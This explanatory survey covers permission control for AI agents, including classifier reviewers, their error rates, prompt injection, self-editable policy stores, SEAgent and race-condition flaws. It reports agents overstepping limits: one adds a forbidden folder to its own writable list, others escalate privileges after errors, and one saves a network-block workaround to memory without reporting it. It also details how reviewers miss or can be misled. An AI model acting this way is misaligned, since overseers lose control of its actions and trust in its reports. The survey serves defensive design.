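| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, most tool calls, and the project's standing instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| What it does not see | Tool results and the agent's own messages | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
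| What happens at the limit | The software goes back to asking the user | The software stops the turn |

An unattended Claude Code run has nobody to ask, so at the limit it leaves the call blocked and carries on. If the classifier returns no verdict, the call does not run. Codex tells the agent not to seek a refused result another way. Its user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer can still refuse it. Claude Code's classifier also accepts an approval the user types in conversation if the message names both the action and what makes it dangerous. This approval normally covers one action.

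Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier because injected instructions arrive in them, and hides the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. But without them, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. It would receive the manager's request to deal with the invoice and a proposed payment to the account ending 4471, but nothing showing whether that number came from the vendor directory or the email. OpenAI's reviewer can read the directory entry, but it may also read the email, which an attacker could have written to persuade it.

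Claude Code has a partial workaround for this. The operator's code can attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier treats the note as coming from the application. The firm's code could compare the account with the directory and report only whether they match.

### How often reviewing models are wrong

A reviewer can approve something it should have stopped or block something legitimate, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that favors blocking, then reasons more carefully about the calls it flagged. In tests of an earlier version, Anthropic found that the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real actions in which Claude had gone too far. Using both stages blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of the actions that went too far. The tests included only 52 such actions,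 so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tests both products, along with Qwen Code, on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files.

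| Tester and test | Reviewer | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions that went too far | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | Claude Code | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, synthetic actions that went too far | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% of calls that users had approved |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% | Not applicable |
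| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Much of the gap between the vendors' figures and those of Yang and colleagues probably comes from the wording of the requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose, and the benchmark counts deleting a colleague's files as out of scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too.

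Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the products judge the same actions again. Wrong approvals fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. Wrong blocks fell to 2% or 3%. Without that sentence, stronger reviewing models did not consistently improve the results. In a separate comparison of nine models, tool results helped overall only when the scope was explicit, cutting wrong approvals from 9% to 2%.

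The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents ran the 128 tasks again with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the wording was complete, but an office manager's message may leave something out. The tests also involved no attacker trying to mislead the reviewer. Still, "pay the caterer's invoice, up to $2,600, to the account on file" would probably help the assistant's reviewer more than a larger model would.

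Codex can approve an action outside the stated scope because it also rates how risky the action is. In one set of tests with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. For payments, a firm should make lack of authorization enough reason to refuse, whatever the amount.

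Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,215 requests with the access policy and current facts written out. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly and approved only one request it should have refused. Requiring a second model's agreement removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. Because of a format requirement, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable answer in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The system blocked all of these, so the count of blocked actions made the model look cautious when it had failed to answer.

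### When a model is the better reviewer

The main argument for automatic review is that people tire of reviewing requests. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they stopped. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox and would have interrupted a person. Auto-review refused seven of them, and only three ended with a question to the user.

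The testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, so their q is about 0.86, compared with 0.11 for auto mode. In the earlier comparison, granting on demand was safer than shrink-only permissions if q was below 1/n for a task with n emails. With reviewers like the testers, granting on demand is therefore riskier for tasks with two or more emails, while with auto mode it is safer for up to nine. A payment to a plausible account is harder to recognize as dangerous than a clearly dangerous command, so a firm should expect a higher q from both.

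Evidence from real use is weaker. In Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% with the checks switched off, so the test mainly measured the models' own resistance.

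Reviewing models can also be misled. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testing found that Auto-review sometimes approved commands it should have refused, and they do not expect such a system to give firm guarantees. Auto-review does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its purpose may submit a request that looks harmless. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

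Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Sending money to a new payee warrants the same review. The manager can probably give her full attention to two such requests a week, but not to fifty a day.

### Dividing the decisions

In the caterer's invoice example, the firm's written rule could decide ordinary payments, and a model could review calls that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft reply. The manager would be asked only about payments outside the rule. Her screen should show the payee, account and amount, where each came from, and how long her answer will apply, and the system must ensure that the payment it sends is the one she saw. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes reducing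 interruptions further by combining requests into one question when an agent has used up a budget.

*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) supports the design rule that, in any such division, the power to answer a request must not include the power to edit stored policy, and the system should record who wrote each rule. An "always allow" button therefore needs to do two separate things. It approves the current payment, and it proposes a standing rule. The software should accept that rule only from someone entitled to make rules, and only after checking it against the administrator's limits. The manager may have both powers within her own budget, but a classifier or an outside approval service needs only the power to allow or refuse a single call.

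## Protecting the stored state that decides what is allowed

Separating the power to approve an action from the power to edit policy does little good if the agent can edit the policy itself. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an incident with Dispach, a program for running agents that gives each one a tool for changing its own settings. A user wanted a new file in the home folder, which was off limits to the agent. The agent added the folder to its list of writable places and saved the file there. Dispach let the agent widen its permissions without anyone's approval because changing the settings was an allowed action.

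The set of allowed actions, A(t), depends on rules and facts that the system stores somewhere. Let D be the stored items that the permission check reads, and let W(t) be the items that the agent can change at step t, including those it can get other programs to change. A(t) can grow without any grant unless the two sets have nothing in common:

D ∩ W(t) = ∅

Text that the agent reads can influence what it writes, so anything in W(t) is also within reach of a successful prompt injection.

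### An inventory of what the check reads

A reviewer can find the overlap by listing each stored item, who can write to it, and whether the check reads it.

| Stored state | What the check may take from it | Who might be able to write to it | Possible result for the caterer's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings files | Which tools are on, and which calls need approval | The agent, through a file tool or a command shell | Payments no longer need approval |
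| Allow lists and standing rules | Which payees, folders or commands need no question | The agent, through a settings tool | An attacker's account becomes an approved payee |
| Memory | What the user agreed to earlier | The agent, after reading anything | A saved note says the manager approves all catering bills |
| Records of past approvals | Whether an approval exists and what it covers | The agent, if the records are in its working folder | An old approval covers a new invoice |
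| Data labels | Which sources count as trusted | Whoever installs tools, or a model that assigns labels | The email counts as a trusted record |
| Spending counters | How much of the budget remains | The agent, or anyone who can restore a backup | The count returns to zero and the firm pays twice |
| Installed tools | What a call to a named tool will do | The agent, if it can install software, and the tool's publisher | The vendor lookup reads a different directory |
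| Other agents' settings | What a helper may do | Any agent that shares the same folder | The assistant lets a helper pay, then asks it to |
| Business records | The facts that a rule refers to | Staff, and any agent with editing rights | "The account on file" becomes the attacker's |

A false note in an agent's memory can mislead the agent, but it can widen the agent's permissions only if a permission check reads that memory. For example, if a model reads the memory before approving requests, the note can work as a grant of permission.

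Ding and colleagues suggest recording six properties of each stored item: what entitles it to influence an action, who may use it and for which tasks, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and its type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment). The origin and the means of undoing its effects matter most after an incident, when the firm has to find every payment that relied on a false entry. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving such state than to controlling or repairing it.

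Developers can easily miss an item in this inventory, as published flaws show. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records a flaw that let an attacker run code on a developer's computer. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to change a project's settings file without the user's approval. The inventory should also include files that don't exist yet. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox, before version 2.1.2, left one settings file unprotected if it was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create that file and use it to run commands outside the sandbox after a restart.

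### Ordinary requests that lead an agent to widen its limits

Hossain and Mahmud divide Dispach's settings into three groups. Capability settings control what the agent can do, such as which tools are on. Scope settings control where it can act and who can reach it. Gate settings control enforcement, such as the list of forbidden commands. They changed the settings tool to block changes to six scope and gate settings, and they call this check a floor. The tool blocks these changes even when the owner asks for them in conversation, because it can't distinguish the owner's message from a stranger's. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the file directly.

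They tested this with 18 requests. Six described a goal that the agent could reach most directly by changing a protected setting, six named the protected change, and six asked for changes the agent was allowed to make. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected change across six passes.

| Defense | When the request described a goal | When the request named the change |
|---|---|---|
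| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions naming the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Floor | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Written instructions worked only when the request used the same vocabulary as the instructions. For example, one user asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, without mentioning the setting that controls this. With no defense, the model opened the agent to other machines on the network in five of six passes. Combining both sets of instructions still let through 4 of 36 protected changes.

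With the floor in place, two models still attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases across two versions of the floor. No protected changes were saved because the tool refused every attempt. Single-pass tests gave similar results. Without the floor, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved protected changes in 5 of 11 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 8 of 11, but neither saved any with it.

Every request told the agent that it could change its settings, so the rates would probably be lower without that encouragement. The requests also used only a few wordings. The floor protects only one route, which is a bigger problem for designers. An agent with a command shell can rewrite the settings file directly, and the floor allows the capability change that turns on the shell. The first inventory was also incomplete. Hossain and Mahmud have since extended the floor from six settings to nine categories, adding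 the owner's connected accounts and the choice of which skills may run code.

### Errors that lead agents around access controls

An agent may also get around a limit because a task has failed. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues studied this with no attacker present. They ran agents in containers that simulated seven ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a web page that returned a 404 error, and a file the agent wasn't allowed to read. The main tests covered four agent systems (Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent, OpenAI Codex and Claw Code) and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A small pilot used Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

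A language model searched the recorded runs for 13 kinds of unsafe behavior. In a sample, its labels matched human experts' labels 96.5% of the time. Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity, and the agents did not mention about half of these behaviors in their final reports. In 406 successful runs without errors, the model found only three unsafe behaviors, two of them minor.

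The 64.9% figure covers much more than permissions, since it includes false claims about results and unwanted emails to strangers. It also depends on the mix of errors, because the rate was 10.6% when a script needed missing software, 80.0% when the system denied access to a file, and 89.4% when a file required administrator rights.

Those last two errors are the most relevant to permissions. In 144 runs of these tasks with GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases of privilege escalation, which includes planning or trying to use administrator rights as well as succeeding. They also counted 13 cases in which an agent changed, or tried to change, a protected file's access settings. All four systems used the same model, but Magentic-One accounted for 30 of the 66 cases and 10 of the 13, so the software around the model makes a large difference.

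Some of these cases are debatable. The user had asked for the file's contents, and in the denied-access task the container let the agent use administrator rights without a password, so a person in the same position might have assumed this was allowed. But one agent used those rights to print every value stored in its environment, which exposed the researchers' own OpenAI key. Even if the other cases were acceptable, an agent shouldn't run under an account that can become administrator.

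In the pilot, an agent found a way around a network block and saved it to its project memory, where later sessions could read it. The agent mentioned the workaround in its final answer but not the saved note. The researchers did not test whether a later session would use the workaround.

The models in the study are no longer the newest, and current ones may behave differently. More reasoning did not reduce the rate. Refusing the forbidden action itself is more precise than stopping every run after ten steps, which would have prevented 20% of the unsafe runs but also cut short 10.6% of the successful, error-free runs.

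### The confused deputy

An outsider who lacks permission to change a file can sometimes get a program to change it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write its debugging output to a file they named. The company also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used. The statistics file was in the compiler's own directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file there, and the directory also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

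The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license, and it could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever the directory gained another sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

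Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe when the company added the license. Widening an agent's permissions during a task can have the same effect. Suppose the firm lets the assistant edit the vendor directory so that it can correct old phone numbers. An attacker posing as the caterer then emails to say that the caterer's bank details have changed. The attacker was never given permission to edit the directory, but may get the assistant to do it. If the assistant makes the change, the attacker's account is on file, so the payment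 rule works as designed and allows the payment.

Prompt injection is a form of the same problem, which is why David C called a language model a "confusable deputy". Surapani and colleagues recommend recording who delegated authority to whom separately from where information came from, and checking both records at every tool call.

Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler's code determined which reference went with which output, but a language model chooses which reference to use. If the assistant holds references to both the vendor directory and its own notes, a persuasive email can still lead it to write to the directory. The firm should therefore withhold the directory reference while the assistant is handling email from outsiders.

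### Tracing where a request came from

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose SEAgent, which blocks a tool call when the information that led to it came from the wrong place. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfill the user's request q. They define privilege escalation as any action a for which

a ∉ T(q)

This counts unnecessary actions that the agent had permission to take. It doesn't count an action that the request needs but that the user had no right to ask for. Nobody can list T(q) in advance, so SEAgent looks for suspicious flows of information instead. Ji and colleagues identify five routes to privilege escalation:

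- a malicious user's own request
- instructions hidden in a tool's result
- instructions hidden in a database that the agent searches for background information
- a message from one agent to another that has more permissions
- an unverified agent, installed from a third party, that misuses its tools

Messages between agents can also create a confused deputy problem. In one demonstration, a third-party search agent had no access to a smart lock, but the trusted agent that controlled the lock opened the door when the search agent requested it.

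SEAgent works in three steps.

1. Before deployment, someone labels every tool, agent and database. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. A tool's labels state whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trusted or unfiltered, and whether they contain personal data. Agents are either trusted or unfiltered.
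2. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent draws a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and each arrow is a message, a call or a result.
3. When an agent proposes a tool call, SEAgent compares the path leading to that call with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first match allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call runs.

The rules in the experiments denied four kinds of path:

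- from unfiltered external content to a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity
- from highly sensitive personal data to the email-sending tool
- from an unfiltered database to any tool above low sensitivity
- from an unfiltered agent to any tool above low sensitivity, even through a trusted agent

Ji and colleagues call this mandatory access control, which normally means that users and programs cannot override the administrator's rules. SEAgent is less strict because, when a rule requires it to ask the user, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent rule that takes priority in later decisions. SEAgent's own rule database therefore belongs in the inventory.

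The table compares SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, a design that runs each tool separately under its own model.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No defense | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent benchmark, harmful actions | 7.2% to 21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent benchmark, data theft | 43.3% to 46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned database, read by IsolateGPT's planner | 49.7% to 80.0% | 43.0% to 54.6% | 0% |
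| AgentDojo benchmark | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

Attacks between agents had no large benchmark, so Ji and colleagues relied on a case study, in which SEAgent kept the door locked.

If the labels are correct, the zeros follow almost directly from the rules, which block consequential actions after untrusted input whether or not the user wanted them. If the firm labels incoming email as unfiltered, SEAgent will block payment of the caterer's invoice. It will do so even if the agent first looks up the account in the vendor directory, because the rule matches any path from the email to the payment. The firm would need an exception to allow the payment, and any email could then trigger any payment unless the exception also checked the payee and the amount.

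Ji and colleagues also measured false alarms on API-Bank, a benchmark with 214 tasks and 52 tools. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both among those that needed three or more tools (5.1% of that group). In both, the agent tried to take a consequential action after consulting Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the protection, and anyone can edit Wikipedia. Reviewers should therefore treat a change of label as carefully as a new permission.

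The rule checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average. In the main API-Bank test, SEAgent took 9.0 to 12.8 seconds per task, about the same as the undefended agent, while IsolateGPT took 22.0 to 64.4 seconds. In a test with its memory component turned on, SEAgent used about a third more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the undefended agent and took roughly two to three times as long. It scored 68.3% overall, compared with 73.0% for the undefended agent, and 50.0% compared with 74.4% on tasks that needed two tools. In longer multi-agent tasks, the memory component cut token use by 32% to 39%, though Ji and colleagues had turned off rule enforcement for that test.

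In many agents, an instruction from an email can enter memory and affect a later task with no record that it came from outside. Although it has drawbacks, SEAgent's memory component solves this problem. SEAgent clears the agents' context and the graph after each request, but keeps past messages and tool results in a separate store, each with a record of its source. When a later request needs an old entry, SEAgent restores the entry and the link to its source, so the rules still treat an old email as outside text. The model that searches the store can select entries but not rewrite them.

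SEAgent's labels stay fixed while it runs, so it has no way to notice that a familiar tool has started to do something new.

### When the agent changes under an existing grant

A user grants permissions to an agent that has particular instructions, tools and memories, all of which can change while the permissions are in force. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user has authorized to find out why a test fails. The agent might save untrusted tool output as a lasting rule, replace a local testing routine with one that uses the network, or pass the next stage of work to a helper that releases software. The changed agent would still have the access that the user gave to its earlier version.

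Zhang and Zhang attach two limits to each grant. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of protected effects the agent may ever cause under the grant, and only a new grant from the user can replace it. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that leave the grant in force, which might include a new note in memory but not a new tool. After any change outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action's effects would be within B.

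While the grant is in force, the system can propose a new set of allowed effects, P′(t). It can always remove effects, but it needs evidence of a kind specified in the grant to add any. The monitor then keeps only what the ceiling allows:

P(t) = P′(t) ∩ B

The security proof is a short chain. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor expects from action a, and Eff(a) the effects that a really has:

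Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B

So the agent cannot cause a protected effect outside B, no matter how it changes. The proof assumes that the monitor checks every protected action, that the agent can't modify the monitor, and that helpers receive no more authority than a user granted.

Installing or updating a tool can undermine the first requirement for the guarantee, that the monitor has correct information about what each call can do. For example, if an update makes the vendor lookup send each query to an outside server, the monitor still treats the call as only a lookup. The guarantee then fails even if all the remaining checks pass. The monitor must therefore reassess what each call can do after any installation or update.

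Evidence for adding effects needs similar care. Passing tests or a long record without errors might justify letting the agent use more of what B allows. But if the agent can produce that evidence itself, so can an attacker who controls the agent, and B is then the only limit still protecting the user. When the user needs a tighter guarantee, Zhang and Zhang recommend evidence from outside the session, such as an independent evaluation or a fresh confirmation by a person.

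*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) considers agents that edit their own code, keep several modified versions running and sometimes return to an earlier one. Each version can comply with the policy on its own, yet together they can exercise more authority than anyone intended. For example, an assistant and its copy can both pay the caterer. Restoring yesterday's version can also lead to a second payment if it resets the spending counter to yesterday's value.

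### Keeping policy out of the agent's reach

Rules, labels, counters and approval records are safest in a store that only the monitor can write to, under an operating system account that the agent's tools cannot use. A counter there stays correct when someone copies or restores the agent. The protection has to cover every route to the store, including the command shell, helper agents, files that don't exist yet and other names for the same file, such as symbolic links.

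Asking for approval before the agent edits a sensitive file gives weaker protection. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers this, but its security guide warns that commands and other tools may still change such files and that automatic approval modes can skip the request. The guide also says that instructions to the model "aren't an enforcement boundary", which fits the results from Dispach.

Some agents need to propose changes to their own limits. The system can accept such a proposal if it treats the write as a request for a grant. The agent submits the change to the monitor, which works out which actions the change would newly allow and asks someone entitled to approve them. Policy changes from a model that rewrites policy after reading tool results, as Progent's does, should go through the same process. Hossain and Mahmud's floor refuses any change to five of its six settings because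 the tool can't always determine whether a new value is narrower or wider. A monitor with the same limitation should treat every unclear change as a wider one.

Memory needs a different rule, because an agent that can't write to its memory is much less useful. The agent can keep writing as long as each entry stays labeled with its source and no entry counts as proof of approval in any check. The manager's approvals should go straight from her screen to the monitor's store.

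Staff have to update the vendor directory, so the firm can't block all changes to it. It can make sure that no agent has permission both to edit the directory and to pay the accounts listed in it. It can also require a person to confirm any changed account with the vendor before the first payment to it, using contact details the firm had before the change.

A newly installed tool should start with no permissions and an unfiltered label. Before turning it on, the reviewer should ask what it makes possible in combination with the existing tools. The compiler's license to write statistics, for example, was harmless until a customer could choose where the compiler wrote. Updates need the same review, and the monitor should suspend any grant that depends on the changed tool until the review is complete.

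## Checks that go stale before the action runs

Even if only the monitor can write to its rules and approval records, a correct decision can be out of date by the time the action runs. Let c be the moment when the monitor checks a call, and u the later moment when the call takes effect. The check establishes that

a ∈ A(c)

but the firm needs

a ∈ A(u)

Between the check and the action, a colleague may edit the caterer's bank details, the manager may withdraw her approval, or a second helper may use up the budget. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. They have dealt with it in operating systems since the 1970s, and some of their fixes have held up much better than others.

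### A file name that comes to mean another file

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analyzes the standard case. Suppose a set-user-ID program owned by root, the administrator, must save a log to a file that an ordinary user names. Root can write to any file, so the program first checks whether the user could write to this one.

1. It calls *access*, which reports whether the user may write to the file with that name.
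2. If the answer is yes, it calls *open* with the same name and writes to the file.

Unix gained the access call in 1979 to solve the confused deputy problem, which Tymshare's compiler had. But a file name is a path through folders, and the system follows that path again on every call. If someone changes where the path leads after the access call, the program writes to a different file from the one it checked. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw in their logging feature.

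Bishop and Dilger show that an attacker needs two conditions. The programming condition is that the program leaves an interval between a check and an action that relies on it. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. Let w(x) be true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to in the interval. For a file f inside folders d1 to dn,

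w(d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(d1) ∨ w(d2) ∨ … ∨ w(dn) ∨ w(f)

where ∨ means "or", so control over any one part of the path is enough. "The account on file for the vendor who sent this invoice" is also a path. It leads from the email to a vendor, from the vendor to a directory record, and from the record to an account number, and an outsider who can change any one of those links can change where the money goes.

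### Three remedies that have lasted

A program can hold a stable reference to a file instead of relying on its name. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a descriptor, a number tied to the file itself. The descriptor still refers to the same file even if other users rename or replace anything along the path. However, anyone with write access to the file can still change its contents.

A program can also combine the check and the use in one operation. It starts a helper process that permanently gives up the administrator's powers, opens the file as the ordinary user, and passes the open file back. The operating system checks the user's rights when it opens the file, so there is no separate check to go stale.

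The third remedy is to restrict how the system resolves names, for example by refusing paths that pass through links or by starting from a folder that only trusted users can change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the operating system's standard defenses. The remedy is meant to stop untrusted users from changing what a name refers to, but it leaves the interval between the check and the action, so it works only as long as the designer is right about who can change the path.

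### Why repeated checks failed

The helper process is slow compared with typical file operations. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, looked for a faster method that would work on existing systems. They first proved that no fixed sequence of checks can be safe if the system has no operation that combines the check with the action and the attacker wins every race. Such an attacker can swap the files so that every check runs on a permitted file and every other call runs on the forbidden one, which leaves no inconsistency for the program to detect.

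They then assumed that the attacker wins each race only with some probability p. Their program checked and opened the file, repeated both calls k more times, and verified that it had opened the same file every time. An attacker would have to win 2k + 1 races. If the races were independent, the chance of success would be about

p^(2k+1)

In Dean and Hu's experiments on ordinary programs, the attacker's chance of winning a single race, p, ranged from about one in a million to about one in ten. With k = 7, the attacker has to win 15 races, and the estimated chance of winning them all falls below 10⁻¹⁵.

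A year later, in a paper also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated this defense at k = 7 in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. The formula was sound, but the value of p came from one attack program, and Borisov and colleagues wrote a better one. To win fifteen races in a row 92% of the time, an attacker has to win each race about 99.4% of the time. Dean and Hu had warned that an attacker who kept in step with the program could push p close to 1. Borisov and colleagues also built a stronger version of the defense that varied the sequence of calls at random. Even with 100 extra rounds, attacks on it succeeded in between 19% and 88% of trials.

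Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs must never use the access call. On their Linux machine, the sound method, a helper process, took 135 microseconds. The broken defense took 30 microseconds with seven extra rounds and 393 with a hundred, so the helper process was about a ten-thousandth of a second slower than the seven-round version. In 2008, Tsafrir and others published another probabilistic defense. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) defeated it and, like Borisov and colleagues, advised programmers to use methods with a proof of security.

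A shorter gap between the check and the action makes an accident less likely. It also makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the skill of attackers the designer doesn't know, so a measured success rate is a poor guarantee of safety. Anyone who proposes to make an agent safe by checking more often, or slightly closer to the action, should have to explain why this problem doesn't apply to their case.

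### Seconds instead of microseconds

The gap between check and action is far longer for an agent than for a Unix program, because the model has to read the result of one call before it chooses the next. Researchers have only recently begun to study this problem in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by topic and found two that were mainly about it. Rashidi traces the problem to a wider habit of treating authorization as "checked once and trusted forever", which also affects tools that users approve at installation. The same failure occurs when an approval shown for one object is applied to another, or when a service relies on an old copy of an access list.

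*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two papers, introduces TOCTOU-Bench, which consists of the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that need at least two tool calls. It tests three defenses, using GPT-4o as the main model. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage "check first, then act" plans. The second detects risky pairs of calls. The third combines such a pair into a single tool, so that the model does no thinking between the two calls.

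Their figures count quite different things.

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 56 of 66 | Tasks whose reference solution reads something and later acts as if it had not changed, as judged by hand |
| 55 down to 53 | The agent's own plans with this pattern, out of 66, before and after the rewriting, also judged by hand |
| 25% and 14% | Share of the hand-labeled cases that the detector found, in the reference solutions and in the agent's own plans |
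| 1.70 down to 0.07 seconds | Average time between the two risky calls, before and after fusing, in the Slack tasks only |
| 12% down to 8% | Executed runs that contained a vulnerability, before and after applying all three defenses |

The study labeled 56 tasks as vulnerable but did not measure how many an attacker could exploit. In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the labels establish the programming condition but provide little evidence of the environmental one. A task that reads a calendar and then adds an event counts as vulnerable even if nobody else can edit the calendar. The high proportion still suggests that a designer should expect an interval between the check and the action in almost any task with several steps, and focus on who can change what during it.

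Rewriting the request barely helped. Lilienthal and Hong think this is because the requests were so explicit that they left little choice of plan. The detector scored 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. It did poorly because a model had labeled the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without seeing the request or the plan.

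The final row of the table is hard to reconcile with the others. Hand labeling found 55 of the 66 original plans vulnerable, or 83%, yet the combined test starts from 12%, or about 8 runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may include only runs the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about 8. If so, the improvement to 8% would mean that a detector that misses most cases flagged about three fewer runs, which would show very little about how many vulnerable runs remained.

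Fusing the calls is the most promising of the three defenses, but it shortens the gap without closing it. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning nothing else can happen in the middle, but another program could still act during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Fusing can also come too late. In one published run, the agent listed the Slack channels, read the messages and composed its reply before the system replaced its last call with a fused "list channels and send". The agent had already chosen where to reply and what to say based on what it read earlier. A fused tool is safe only if it checks the condition the agent relied on and does not act when that condition no longer holds.

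### How often a random change falls in the gap

Suppose that the page or record an agent relies on changes at random, once a minute on average. The chance that at least one change falls in a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−g/60)

For the two gaps that Lilienthal and Hong measured, this gives:

- g = 1.70: 1 − e^(−0.0283) ≈ 2.8%
- g = 0.07: 1 − e^(−0.00117) ≈ 0.12%

Fusing the calls therefore prevents about 96% of accidental collisions, but the remaining risk adds up. Over a hundred such actions, the chance of at least one collision is about 94% with the long gap and about 11% with the short one.

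The formula assumes that the changes are independent of the agent's actions. Someone who controls the page can choose when it changes and try again after a failure, so neither percentage estimates that person's chance of success. Dean and Hu's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ rested on a similar assumption.

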